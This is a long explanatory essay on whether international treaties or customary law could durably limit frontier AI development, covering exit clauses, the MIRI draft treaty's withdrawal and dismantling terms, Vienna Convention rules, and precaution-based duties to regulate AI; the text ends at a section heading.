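# Whether international commitments on frontier AI can be made to last

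## How international rules are made, changed and ended

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, and the work of building them. Governments have begun to discuss whether to limit that work together, because they fear that such systems could help people make weapons, break into infrastructure or escape human control. Any limit they agree on would have to survive changes of leadership, commercial pressure and advances in the technology. States can commit themselves under international law in several ways, some of which are much easier for a later government to undo than others.

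Lawyers usually start from Article 38 of the Statute of the International Court of Justice, the United Nations court for disputes between states. Its drafters wrote the text in 1920 for an earlier court. The International Court of Justice (2019) has described the article's primary sources of law as treaties, custom and general principles of law. Peremptory norms are not on that list because the term describes a rule's rank, not its origin.

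### Treaties

A treaty is a written agreement between states that is binding under international law. The general rules for making, interpreting, changing and ending treaties are in the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), which took effect in 1980. The United Nations counts 119 parties to it. Its rules also reach states that are not parties, because its drafters largely wrote down customary rules that states already had to follow, as LegaCarta's *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* explains. Scholars still disagree about whether particular articles are customary law.

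The 1997 convention on anti-personnel mines is a typical treaty. Its parties may not use, stockpile, produce or transfer the weapons, and a state that never joined owes nothing under it. States usually join in two steps, signature and ratification. A government that has signed need only avoid acts that would defeat the treaty's purpose, and it can end that duty by making clear that it will not join. Ratification, the formal act of consent that normally follows approval at home, makes the state a party once the treaty is in force.

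Once a treaty is in force for a state, the state must perform it in good faith, and under Article 27 of the Vienna Convention it cannot use its domestic law to justify a failure to do so. A new government therefore inherits its predecessor's treaties. If a parliament repeals the statute that put a treaty into effect at home, the state is still bound by the treaty under international law.

### Custom

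Customary international law is unwritten. According to the International Law Commission's *Draft conclusions on identification of customary international law* (2018), a rule of custom requires both a general practice of states and acceptance of that practice as law (*opinio juris*). The Commission is a UN body of jurists, and its conclusions restate the law. They are not themselves binding, though courts and governments rely on them.

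For example, states do not try another country's serving head of state in their national criminal courts, and they consider themselves legally obliged not to, so this immunity is custom. They also roll out red carpets for visiting presidents, perhaps just as reliably, but no government thinks that a missing carpet breaks the law. The Commission calls this kind of practice "mere usage or habit".

A customary rule binds even states that never signed a treaty. The main exception is the persistent objector, a state that objected while the rule was forming and has kept objecting since. A customary rule can also match a rule in a treaty, and a state that leaves the treaty must still obey the customary rule.

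### General principles and peremptory norms

General principles of law, according to the Peace Palace Library's guide to legal research, are principles that the Court adapts from national legal systems for matters that neither treaty nor custom governs. One example is the rule that a final judgment settles a dispute, so the loser cannot bring the same case again. National courts nearly everywhere apply some version of this rule, and an international tribunal can apply it without relying on a treaty. Principles this broad could shape how states carry out an AI agreement, but it is hard to see how they could supply a specific technical limit.

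A norm is peremptory, or *jus cogens*, if states as a whole accept that it allows no derogation and that only a later norm of the same rank can change it. Derogation is when particular states agree to set a rule aside between themselves, which is lawful for most rules. For example, two neighbours can waive a customary fishing right between themselves. But a treaty to supply each other with slaves would be void from the start, because the prohibition of slavery is peremptory.

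The International Law Commission's *Draft conclusions on identification and legal consequences of peremptory norms* (2022) end with a non-exhaustive list of eight such norms, including the prohibitions of aggression, genocide and torture. None of the eight is about a particular technology. Most peremptory norms grew out of custom. Entrenchment is any device that makes a rule harder to change than an ordinary one, and peremptory status is its strongest form in international law.

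### Binding rules without a legislature or a compulsory court

Much of what governments sign consists of non-binding commitments, which are declarations, accords or pledges that create no legal obligation. Whether a document is a treaty depends on whether the states meant to put themselves under a legal duty, not on its title. The Vienna Convention covers a written agreement "whatever its particular designation", so a treaty can be called a "memorandum", and calling a document a "charter" does not make it a treaty.

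Treaties and pledges differ in how other states can respond when one goes back on its word. If a state breaks a treaty, the others can hold it legally responsible and, if the breach is serious enough, suspend their own performance. They can protest or withdraw favours if it drops a pledge, but they have no legal claim. Pledges may still carry some legal weight later. The Commission says that a resolution adopted at an intergovernmental conference can be evidence of what states accept as law, although it cannot create customary law by itself.

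Even binding international rules lack the institutional backing of a national statute. A parliament can pass laws over a minority's objections, and a national court can summon an unwilling defendant, but no body has those general powers over states. A treaty creates no obligations for a state without its consent. The UN Security Council comes closest to an exception because some of its decisions bind all UN members, but the United States and China can each veto them.

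The International Court of Justice decides "such disputes as are submitted to it", according to its Statute (quoted in Emory Libraries' *International Law Basics*). It has jurisdiction over a state only with that state's consent, which the state may give in advance through a treaty. States sometimes try to withdraw that consent. Laurence Helfer's *Terminating Treaties* gives the example of the United States, which announced its withdrawal from the protocol that gave the Court jurisdiction over disputes about consular rights. The withdrawal was apparently meant to take effect immediately, although the default rule for treaties without an exit clause requires a year's notice, if they allow exit at all.

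### Seven ways a commitment can fail

A commitment is durable if it continues to constrain the conduct it was written to constrain. It can stop doing so in several ways, some of them lawful, and this section uses one example to illustrate them all. Suppose that a group of states, including the United States and China, ratifies a treaty that caps the computing power used to train any single AI model. Developers measure this "training compute" as a total number of arithmetic operations. The treaty sets the cap at 10²⁷ operations, a figure chosen only for illustration, and makes each party responsible for every developer on its territory.

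1. Lawful exit: a party gives notice under the treaty's withdrawal clause, and once the notice period ends its companies may train models of any size.
2. Formal amendment: the parties agree to replace 10²⁷ with 10³⁰, and training runs that used to be unlawful become routine.
3. Reinterpretation: the text stays the same, but the parties come to read "training" as the first phase of building a model only, which leaves later rounds of training uncounted.
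4. Supersession by a later rule: the same states conclude a broader AI treaty that licenses very large training runs, and the cap lapses because the two cannot operate together.
5. Disuse: governments stop reporting their training runs, nobody protests, and ten years later no ministry behaves as though the cap existed.
6. Open breach: a party stays in the treaty and lets a company train a model with ten times the permitted compute.
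7. Irrelevance: every party complies, but better algorithms let developers build, with a tenth of the permitted compute, the kind of model that the cap was meant to prevent.

Leaving a treaty can be simple. Helfer describes the usual notice of withdrawal as a letter of two or three paragraphs, and most exit clauses do not require a state to give reasons. Arms control treaties are the main exception, though they generally let the withdrawing state judge whether its reasons are good enough.

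Under the Vienna Convention, an amendment to a treaty among many states binds only the parties that accept it, unless the treaty says otherwise. If a treaty capped compute and one state refused to raise the cap, the old cap would still apply between that state and each of the others. The states that wanted the higher cap would therefore still be obliged to that state to stay under the lower one. Amendment is not always a failure, since lowering the cap might keep it useful.

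Parties can reinterpret a treaty without these formalities. Under Article 31 of the Convention, interpreters must take account of later practice that establishes the parties' agreement on what the treaty means. If every party tolerated the narrow reading of "training" for long enough, that reading could become the legally correct one. A single government that adopted it over the others' protests would be in breach, though the breach might be hard to prove.

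On paper, a treaty can end only under its own terms or those of the Vienna Convention, and the Convention has no article on disuse. Helfer notes that in practice treaties do end through disuse, which lawyers call desuetude.

One party's breach of a treaty can entitle others to stop complying. In a treaty between two states, a material breach by one allows the other to terminate. The rules are stricter when there are more parties, but Article 60 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties makes an exception for treaties where a material breach by one party "radically changes the position of every party". Any other party to such a treaty may suspend its own performance. Disarmament treaties are the usual example. A compute cap among rivals would probably qualify, since each holds back on the understanding that the others do too. The first serious violation could then lawfully release all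 the other parties, at least for a time.

The law of treaties offers very little help when a limit becomes irrelevant. Article 62 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties lets a state leave a treaty after a fundamental and unforeseen change of circumstances, under strict conditions, but no article automatically tightens an outdated limit. Only the parties can do that, by amending the treaty or by including a way to update it from the start. Making a cap very hard to amend protects it from a government that wants to loosen it, but also makes it harder to fix if new technology makes it pointless.

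### Whether any treaty limits frontier AI today

As of late November 2026, no binding treaty in force limits the development of frontier AI.

The nearest candidate for a treaty limiting frontier AI is the Council of Europe's framework convention on AI, which opened for signature in September 2024. The European Union, the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Japan have all signed it. To enter into force, it needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe members. Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026) reported in September that only the European Union had ratified it. The convention aims to keep AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law rather than to cap how capable a system may become. A treaty between Britain and Germany entered into force on 8 October, but Report's *Британия и ФРГ ратифицировали договор о сотрудничестве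 в обороне и ИИ* (2026) lists AI in it as a field for closer cooperation.

The other recent steps are proposals, political statements or working arrangements. Singapore proposed a UN framework convention on AI safety in September, as Garekar reported in *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety* (2026). On 23 November, at a summit in Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged states to develop within a year a framework for managing AI risks, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). His technology envoy had already said the framework would be neither a treaty nor a regulation, as HeadTopics' *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados* recorded. Berliner Zeitung's *Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit* found no evidence of a commitment from Washington or Beijing.

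The United States and China agreed in September to set up a channel for AI incidents, but it was not yet operational in mid-November, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a research organisation in Washington, called an AI arms control treaty "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future" in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. Even on autonomous weapons, a narrower subject that the UN has discussed since 2013, states agreed on 21 November only to keep working on a possible accord until 2028, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026).

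The debate about durability concerns a commitment that states have not yet made, and there are four main views on it. One is that states should draft a treaty with demanding conditions for withdrawal. Another would rely on law that binds every state, chiefly custom and perhaps one day a peremptory norm, so that a government that quit a treaty would still have most of the same obligations. People who put more weight on how fast AI changes want to keep commitments revisable, because a limit that suits today's systems may be useless or harmful in a few years. The most sceptical expect a state to keep a deal only as long as it benefits, others can detect cheating, and control over advanced chips makes cheating difficult.

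## The case for a treaty that is hard to leave

A government that wants its successors to keep a promise can begin with the treaty's exit clause. States may set almost any terms for leaving a treaty, and a state that ratifies the treaty accepts those terms. Except on a few special grounds, such as another party's breach, Article 54 of the Vienna Convention allows a party to leave only as the treaty provides or with the consent of all the parties. An attempt to leave any other way has no legal effect, as Helfer explains, and the state may be in breach once it stops complying.

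The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in California, has tried to write such terms for AI. Its staff think that superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, would probably end in catastrophe if anyone built it with present methods. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a full draft treaty with commentary on each article. The United States and China would lead a coalition that bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations and monitors runs above 10²². The cap is strict, since DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took roughly four times as many operations. Any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be kept in a monitored facility.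 An Executive Council, at first just the United States and China, would govern by consensus, and a Coalition Technical Body would run the inspections.

The drafters want barriers to withdrawal because they expect one departure to cause others. When a country leaves a trade agreement, the remaining members lose some trade but can carry on. If a country left this agreement to build superintelligence, the others would face the danger they had held back for years to avoid, and they would have little reason to keep complying.

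### What a state would have to do to leave

Article XV of the MIRI draft begins by giving the agreement unlimited duration. An opponent would therefore have to make a visible decision to leave, rather than simply block renewal, as they could if the treaty expired after ten years.

A party may leave only if it decides that "extraordinary events" related to the agreement's subject matter have jeopardised its "supreme interests". This wording is standard in arms control. Nielsen and Simpson (2004) trace the version in the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) to the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, and the Chemical Weapons Convention uses it too. On paper, the wording stops a state from leaving an AI treaty over something unrelated, such as a tariff dispute.

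The state must then give 12 months' notice to the Technical Body. The NPT requires three months, according to Nonproliferation eLearning's *Withdrawal from the NPT*, and the Chemical Weapons Convention requires 90 days. A year is long for an arms control treaty but ordinary for treaties in general. All the state's duties continue during that year, so it could not lawfully start a banned training run the day after giving notice. The Vienna Convention would also allow it to revoke the notice before it took effect.

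The duty to dismantle hardware is the unusual part. During those 12 months, the departing state must help inspectors certify that it will be unable to build or run dangerous AI after it leaves. It must place all its covered chip clusters, and equipment such as advanced chip-making machines, under control that the Executive Council approves, or make them permanently inoperable. To leave, the United States would have to empty or disable every sizeable AI data centre in the country within a year. The duty could also hurt industries unrelated to AI, since some of the same manufacturing processes produce chips for phones.

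Scher and colleagues acknowledge that these measures go beyond what they could readily find in past withdrawal clauses. The nearest precedent is rather weak. After North Korea announced its exit from the NPT, several governments proposed ways to stop a departing state from keeping nuclear technology it had acquired as a member. The main result was a 2009 UN Security Council resolution that "encouraged" suppliers to get their nuclear items back from a state that withdrew. Ford, writing in the Fletcher Forum, describes the resolution as non-binding.

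Finally, a state that has left remains exposed to what Article XII calls Protective Actions. These include cyber sabotage, seizure of chips and military strikes on AI hardware. A party may take them against any state, member or not, if there is credible evidence that the state is developing superintelligence or is about to. Sanctions and an appeal to the Security Council should come first, except in emergencies. Any action must be necessary and proportionate and must stop once the threat is gone, and the Executive Council reviews it.

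Under the usual exit clause, a state must wait and is then free to do what the treaty prohibited. Under the MIRI draft, a government could still leave, but without the chips that made leaving attractive. It would have to rebuild its AI industry while the coalition refused to sell it equipment and watched for signs of progress.

The drafters also worry about a state that joins, builds up its chip industry and then withdraws. Their text therefore presumes approval for sales of AI chips between members, but not for sales of chip-making equipment, which could supply a country with chips for many years. The Council may also cap annual chip production so that no member can stockpile chips before withdrawing.

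The drafters considered but left out tougher measures, such as switches that would let Washington and Beijing permanently shut off each other's chips. MIRI's 2026 *Summary* describes the exit clause as "a process for orderly withdrawal". The website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* carries a nearly identical clause, *Article XV*, with a different name for the inspecting body. One drafter told a reader online that the team had no particular expertise on withdrawal terms, that this part would need a lot of negotiation, and that the specific terms did not inspire much confidence.

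An earlier draft treaty shows how much the dismantling duty adds. Miotti (2023), in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, proposed a ban that also starts at 10²⁴ operations, and copied the "supreme interests" formula. Withdrawal takes effect six months after the notice arrives. The exit clause does not require the departing state to give up hardware or provide for action against a former member, so a state could spend the six months preparing a huge training run and lawfully start it the day its membership ended.

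The 2023 exit clause is stricter than the MIRI clause in one respect. Like the NPT, it requires a departing state to give a statement of the extraordinary events behind its decision. Even if nobody can overrule the statement, the government must put its reasons in writing, where its allies and its own parliament can attack them. The MIRI drafters could easily add this requirement.

### Other ways out under the Vienna Convention

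If leaving under the treaty's own terms is this hard, a government's lawyers will look for an easier way out in general treaty law. The drafters could try to prevent this by leaving out the exit clause. Under Article 56 of the Vienna Convention, a party cannot leave a treaty with no exit clause unless the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies a right to leave, and even then it must give a year's notice.

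The rule is vague because its drafters disagreed. In 1963 Humphrey Waldock, who was drafting the law of treaties for the International Law Commission, proposed one list of treaties that continue indefinitely, which included disarmament treaties, and another of treaties a state may leave, which included those for technical cooperation in scientific matters. Helfer reproduces both lists. The Commission split over the proposal, and the Convention included neither list.

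A treaty without a withdrawal clause can still be hard to leave. When North Korea tried to leave the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights in 1997, the UN Human Rights Committee replied that the covenant deliberately had no exit clause and that the rights belonged to the people living in the country. North Korea appears to have accepted this, and it later sent in an overdue report. But that reasoning fits an AI treaty less well. A state that wanted to leave would call the treaty scientific cooperation, while its opponents would call it disarmament. If the state won that argument, it could leave after a year with all its chips. An express clause on withdrawal therefore seems safer.

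Breach by another party is a second way out. Article 60 defines a material breach as a repudiation of the treaty that the Convention does not permit, or a violation of a provision essential to the treaty's object or purpose. A compute cap would surely be such a provision, so a government that wanted to be free of the cap would have a motive to accuse a rival of cheating, whether or not the accusation was true. Article 60 also allows a treaty to set its own rules on breach, so drafters can prevent one violation from releasing every party. Scher and colleagues provide for responses that would keep the treaty in force, such as extra monitoring and the surrender of hardware.

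The third way out is Article 62, on fundamental change of circumstances. A state can rely on it only if the parties did not foresee the change, if the old circumstances were an essential basis of their consent, and if the change radically transforms the extent of the obligations still to be performed. A state cannot rely on the article if its own breach caused the change.

### Whether an AI breakthrough would release a state

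The leading case on Article 62, the International Court of Justice's *Gabcikovo-Nagymaros Project* (1997), concerns dams on the Danube. In 1977 Hungary and Czechoslovakia agreed to build a system of locks on the river as a joint investment. Hungary stopped work in 1989. Czechoslovakia then built its own version, which eventually took 80 to 90 per cent of the river's water, and in May 1992 Hungary gave six days' notice that it was terminating the treaty. It offered five legal grounds. One was that circumstances had fundamentally changed, because the treaty had been a vehicle for "socialist integration" and both countries had since become market economies. Hungary also argued that the treaty had once been consistent with environmental protection but would now lead to environmental disaster.

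The International Court of Justice rejected Hungary's argument. It found that the political and economic conditions of 1977 were not so closely tied to the treaty's purpose that they formed an essential basis of the parties' consent. New environmental knowledge was not completely unforeseen, and the treaty had provisions through which the parties could have adapted to it. The changes also had not radically transformed what the parties still had to do. The Court added that the stability of treaty relations requires states to use the plea of changed circumstances only in exceptional cases, and it did not accept the collapse of communism in both countries, which Hungary had cited, as exceptional enough.

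A government that wanted to escape an AI treaty might point to a technical breakthrough, such as a way to train a dangerous system with a hundredth of the compute previously needed. It would be very hard to call this unforeseen. The text drafted by Miotti expressly recognises that dangerous AI will require fewer computing resources over time, and it provides for a review of the threshold at least once a year. The MIRI draft has the Technical Body test new models for the same purpose. As in the Danube case, it is harder to argue that changed circumstances justify leaving a treaty that has its own means of adjusting to them.

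If someone found a reliable way to control superintelligence, a government could argue that the reason for the ban had gone. That argument would run into the same difficulty. The 2023 draft lets an international agency lift the cap when it has compelling evidence that such systems can be built safely, so the parties would have foreseen this development too and agreed on what to do about it.

The Article 62 plea looks more plausible if dangerous training becomes possible on household computers. Parties that agreed to let inspectors into data centres would then have to police millions of homes, which is arguably a radical change in the extent of their obligations. But Scher and colleagues warn in their abstract that new development methods could make the agreement less effective. Negotiators would probably have read such warnings, so the plea would most likely still fail, although no court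 has ruled on anything similar. Drafters could make that outcome more likely by listing in the preamble the developments they expect.

The Danube judgment also bears on when a state can be accused of breach. Between November 1991 and October 1992, Czechoslovakia was building on its own territory and had not yet dammed the river. The International Court of Justice treated this as preparation, which was not itself a wrongful act. If a treaty prohibited only large training runs, a rival could build an enormous secret data centre, and the others could not accuse it of breach until it started a large run. The MIRI draft avoids this problem by making the unmonitored cluster itself a violation.

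### Who decides that supreme interests are at stake

These obstacles matter less if a government can invoke the treaty's exit clause. Both draft AI treaties keep the usual arms control wording, under which a party may leave if "it decides" that its supreme interests are in jeopardy, so the departing state alone judges whether that condition is met.

Some lawyers see a limit on withdrawal that comes from outside the treaty itself. *The Right to Withdraw from the NPT* argues that the right is not unconditional, because the UN Charter empowers the Security Council to act if a withdrawal could threaten international peace. The Council has made little use of this power. The Arms Control Association's *NPT Withdrawal* points out that it did nothing when North Korea's withdrawal was about to take effect. The United States and China can also veto any action against themselves, so the limit would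 not apply to the two states whose departure would matter most.

Under MIRI's draft treaty, a state that leaves gives up any right to AI infrastructure, whatever its reasons for leaving. The draft therefore does not appoint anyone to judge those reasons. An American president could claim that almost anything had jeopardised the country's supreme interests, but the United States would still have to give up its chips.

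This answer works only if someone makes sure the chips are actually removed. A departing United States would remain on the Executive Council during its year of notice. The Council acts by consensus and must approve inspections of suspected secret sites, so the United States could block an inspection of its own territory unless the final rules excluded a departing member from voting. However, the draft gives individual Council members a role in overseeing the removal of hardware, and a party can take Protective Actions without asking the Council first. In practice, then, China would have to enforce the exit terms against the United States, or the other way round.

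### Whether duties can outlast membership

Article 70 of the Vienna Convention releases a state that leaves a treaty from any further obligation to perform it. This is only a default rule, and treaties often depart from it, so a treaty can still bind former members. Many investment treaties protect existing investments for 10, 15 or 20 years after the treaties end. Under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, a state that leaves is still bound by the financial and contractual obligations it built up while it was a party.

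Scher and colleagues mostly avoid the problem by requiring the state to dismantle its hardware before it leaves, while the treaty still plainly applies to it. If it refuses, it commits a breach as a member and remains responsible for that breach after it leaves.

The exit clause, however, has no rule for what happens if the 12 months run out and the data centres are still operating. On an ordinary reading, the state would be out of the treaty and still have its chips, and the only consequence would be an unmet legal obligation. Under the Geneva Conventions of 1949, a state that gives notice of withdrawal during a war remains a party until peace returns and the release and repatriation of protected persons is complete. An AI treaty could similarly provide that a withdrawal takes effect after 12 months or when inspectors certify the dismantling, whichever is later.

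The threat of force against a former member has a weaker legal basis. Members promise not to treat a measured Protective Action as aggression, but that promise presumably lapses for a state that leaves, unless the treaty preserves it. The drafters cite Security Council Resolution 1718, which imposed sanctions on North Korea in 2006 even though it had announced its withdrawal from the NPT. But the Council's power over all UN members comes from the UN Charter, and signing an AI treaty would not give its parties that power.

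The drafters also rely on self-defence, including pre-emptive self-defence. Article 51 of the UN Charter applies where "an armed attack occurs", and it is a stretch to call a training run an armed attack. States cannot solve this by consenting to strikes in a treaty, because the prohibition of aggression is a peremptory norm and no clause could legalise a strike that would otherwise be aggression.

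The drafters' answer is more about how states behave than about law. They argue that states already act against threats to their security, and cite the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran's nuclear facilities in June 2025. They think that an explicit warning deters better than an implicit one, and that writing it down also lets the parties limit what an attacker may do. That seems a fair defence of Article XII as a warning, but it does not show that a court would uphold a strike.

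### Whether harsh terms would keep states out

Exit clauses are partly a form of insurance. A government that is unsure how a treaty will turn out may be more willing to join if it can leave easily. The MIRI draft removes most of that insurance. One reader of the draft asked how a president would persuade politicians and business leaders to give up power permanently, and why the United States would not just accuse China of trying to slow it down.

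The drafters reply that staying out would be no better. Members could keep making and using AI chips under supervision. The coalition would by default refuse to sell AI chips to non-members, and could take Protective Actions against them too. One drafter expects that neither refusing to sign nor withdrawing would look very attractive, because governments would have to be very worried to make such an agreement at all.

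Benefits of membership help keep states in a treaty. *What if Iran Withdraws from the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty?*, a post for the European Society of International Law, observes that leaving may look compelling to a state that gets little from belonging. Access to chips would be a large benefit, and a state would lose it on the day it left. This argument is convincing for a country that imports its chips.

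Access to AI chips is a less convincing reason to join for the United States and China, the two states the treaty most needs. Nvidia, an American company, designs the vast majority of these chips, and China has an emerging supply chain of its own, so neither country would join mainly to be allowed to buy them. Reciprocity is the better argument for both. The United States would accept that it must dismantle its data centres before leaving because China would accept the same. Each would gain a year's warning and some assurance that the other could not leave with its capacity intact. A government should want harsh exit terms if it fears its rival's departure more than it values its own freedom to leave, but not if it expects to win the race.

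The drafters concede that the political will for their agreement does not yet exist. MIRI suggests that the two countries start with a joint pledge not to use AI against critical infrastructure, then track their hardware, notify each other of major training runs and test verification methods together. Binding limits would follow once those methods had a track record. This would let each government see how inspection works before it puts its chips under a binding agreement, but the strict exit terms would apply only at the last stage, and until then either side could leave with few legal consequences.

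## The case for relying on law that binds every state

Even a strict exit clause binds only the states that ratified the treaty. Some lawyers would therefore rely partly on general international law, which would still bind a government that left an AI treaty or never joined one. But it is hard to show that this law already contains duties about AI and that they are specific enough to matter.

### What a state still owes after it leaves

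Article 43 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties confirms that a state that leaves a treaty keeps any matching duty it has outside the treaty. A state that left the Genocide Convention, for example, would still have to refrain from genocide, because customary international law also prohibits it. Article 43 creates no new duties. Under Article 38, a treaty rule can bind states that never joined the treaty if the rule becomes customary law.

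In *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), the International Court of Justice held that a customary rule continues to apply alongside a treaty rule even if the two have the same content. The United States had trained and armed rebels who were fighting Nicaragua's government, and had laid mines in Nicaraguan harbours. The Court could not apply the UN Charter's ban on the use of force, because the United States had excluded most disputes under treaties with many parties when it accepted the Court's jurisdiction decades earlier. The United States argued that the Court could not apply the older customary rules either, because the Charter had replaced them. The Court rejected this argument and found that the United States had broken the customary rules on force and intervention.

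The Court took the same approach to climate change in July 2025, in a non-binding opinion requested by the UN General Assembly (United Nations, *Advisory opinion of the International Court of Justice*, 2025). It rejected some participants' argument that the climate treaties were a carefully balanced package that displaced all other rules on the subject. The Court said that a specialised treaty displaces a general rule only if the two conflict or the parties evidently meant it to. It found neither, so states have climate duties under both treaties and customary law. The drafters of an AI treaty could avoid this dispute by stating that the treaty leaves other duties intact.

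The Court also said that states outside the climate treaties still have customary duties. Such a state can meet them by cooperating with the treaties' members in an equivalent way, but it has the burden of showing that its policies comply. On the Court's view, the United States therefore still has climate duties, even though it gave notice in January 2025 that it was leaving the Paris Agreement.

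An AI treaty could work similarly. Suppose a treaty bans superintelligence and, to make the ban enforceable, also caps training runs at 10²⁷ operations and lets inspectors into data centres. After many years the ban has become customary law, but the cap and the inspections have not. A new government then gives notice and lawfully leaves the treaty.

Once a government has left the treaty, it can train a model with 10²⁸ operations and send the inspectors home, but it is still prohibited from building superintelligence. If it tries, other states can demand that it stop and hold it legally responsible. They can also take countermeasures, which are normally unlawful steps such as withholding promised trade benefits. The government cannot defend itself by saying it has left the treaty, because the other states are relying on customary international law.

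The duty that remains after a state leaves a treaty is harder to enforce than the treaty duty was. Without inspectors, other states might not learn of the project until it was nearly finished. They might also have no court to go to, since a state that leaves a treaty usually withdraws the consent to jurisdiction it gave there. Even a judgment may have little effect. The United States refused to comply with the *Nicaragua* ruling and vetoed a Security Council resolution calling on it to comply.

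It would be very hard to argue that customary international law bans superintelligence today. A more promising argument is that duties states already have cover AI.

### The argument that states must already regulate AI

Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, make the fullest version of this argument. All three teach law at the Chinese University of Hong Kong. Their reasoning runs roughly as follows:

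1. AI carries a risk of human extinction that is not trivial, although experts disagree about its size.
2. Precaution is a general principle of international law, so scientific uncertainty does not excuse a state from acting against a threat of serious or irreversible harm.
3. The right to life requires states to protect people from such threats, including those that private companies create.
4. States therefore already have a legal duty to regulate AI so as to reduce the risk of extinction.

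Druzin and colleagues cite a 2022 survey in which over a third of AI researchers thought AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. They place extinction among the risks whose existence scientists dispute, without claiming it is likely, and argue that the law of precaution covers such risks too. They also think humanity may get only one chance, because people who lost control of a superintelligent system might never regain it.

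The best-known statement of precaution is Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a UN conference on the environment in 1992. Under it, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible environmental damage. Small island states had argued for this approach the year before, when the evidence that people were changing the climate was weaker than it is now. Vanuatu's ambassador said they could not wait for conclusive proof: "The proof, we fear, will kill us." People who worry about superintelligence make much the same argument.

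To extend precaution from the environment to AI, Druzin and colleagues point to later agreements that apply it to chemicals, biotechnology and food safety. They add that environmental law was from the start partly about protecting people, since the Rio Declaration put human beings at the centre of its concerns.

States' duty to act comes from the right to life. This right appears in the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights and in regional treaties, and the three scholars also consider it part of customary international law. They accept that human rights law does not yet bind companies directly, but a state must protect people from what companies do. The UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the covenant, says that this duty covers reasonably foreseeable threats and that a state can violate the right to life even if nobody dies. The European Court of Human Rights has found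 similar duties for dangerous activities, in cases about a rubbish tip and a reservoir close to people's homes.

### What the duty would require

A state would have to keep assessing the risks of AI and pass laws that deter threats to life. Druzin and colleagues take the details from the European Court of Human Rights, which expects states to regulate the licensing, setting up, operation, security and supervision of dangerous activities. For a country with a leading AI developer, this would presumably mean an authority that knows what the company is training and can refuse it a licence. A government that relied entirely on companies' voluntary policies would be in breach. If an AI system killed people, the state would have to investigate and prosecute those responsible. It would also have to cooperate with other states, because precaution includes sharing information about risks and agreeing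 on how to deal with them.

The duty does not specify how much compute is too much, whether companies should pause, or how much risk a government may accept. International courts usually let each state choose how to protect life, and Druzin and colleagues leave the form of regulation for others to work out.

They sketch a stricter version, in which no AI product could go on the market until its possible harms, including extinction, were fully understood. The developer would have to show that the product was safe, instead of the government having to show that it was dangerous. This would come close to a ban on frontier AI, since nobody fully understands these systems. But the authors concede that this reading of precaution lacks enough international support. In 2010, the International Court of Justice declined to shift the burden of proof in this way in a dispute between Argentina and Uruguay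 over pulp mills on a shared river.

### What the 2025 climate opinion adds

The climate opinion, issued a few months after the article, strengthens part of the argument. The Court confirmed that customary international law obliges every state to prevent significant harm to the environment, including the climate. This is a duty of due diligence, so a state must make a serious effort with the means it has but does not have to succeed. A government that had a good law but never enforced it would be in breach, while one that regulated its industry properly and still suffered an accident would not necessarily be.

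The law requires more effort from a state when harm is more likely or would be more severe. The possible harm from AI is about as bad as any could be, so even a modest probability might call for considerable effort. The Court also agreed with an earlier ruling by the law of the sea tribunal that a state fails in due diligence if it disregards "plausible indications of potential risks". A government therefore could not excuse inaction by saying that scientists had yet to agree.

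Some of the duties in the climate opinion are procedural. A state must assess the risks of a planned activity that may do significant harm across borders, and it sometimes has to notify and consult other states. It must also make good-faith efforts towards collective action, though it need not conclude a treaty. If similar duties applied to AI, the United States would have to study the dangers of an exceptionally large training run before the run started, and might also have to tell China about it.

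Gilbert + Tobin's *A landmark climate verdict*, a law firm's summary, highlights the Court's finding that states owe the duty of prevention to the international community as a whole. Any state can therefore object to a breach, even if it has suffered no special harm. In *The 2025 International Court of Justice Advisory Opinion on Obligations of States*, Foster (2025) reads the opinion as requiring states to do their utmost under both treaties and custom. If states also owed a duty on AI to the international community as a whole, Barbados could bring a complaint about a laboratory in California, provided some court had jurisdiction.

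One obstacle to applying this to AI is that the duty the Court described protects the environment, and a rogue AI system that shut down hospitals or power grids would not ordinarily count as an environmental problem. An older and broader rule might fill the gap. In 1949, after British warships struck mines in Albanian waters, the Court held that a state must not knowingly let others use its territory for acts that violate other states' rights. The environmental duty is partly based on that case. A lawyer could argue that the case should also support a duty about dangerous AI, but no international court has said so.

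The other obstacle is that the evidence of risk is weaker for AI than for climate change. The Court set a stringent standard for climate change because it considered the risk "indisputably established". It relied on the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which showed that serious harm was already happening. Druzin and colleagues themselves say that scientists have reached no consensus on extinction from AI. If a government studied the question honestly, concluded that the risk was tiny and chose light rules, it would have a decent defence under due diligence, whereas a government that did the same about greenhouse gases would not.

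Responsibility would be easier to assign for AI than for climate change. Every country's emissions contribute to climate change, so it is hard to say what share of the harm any one state caused. But a single company in a single country could build a dangerous AI system, and there would then be much less doubt about which government should have stopped it.

### Whether precaution is binding outside environmental law

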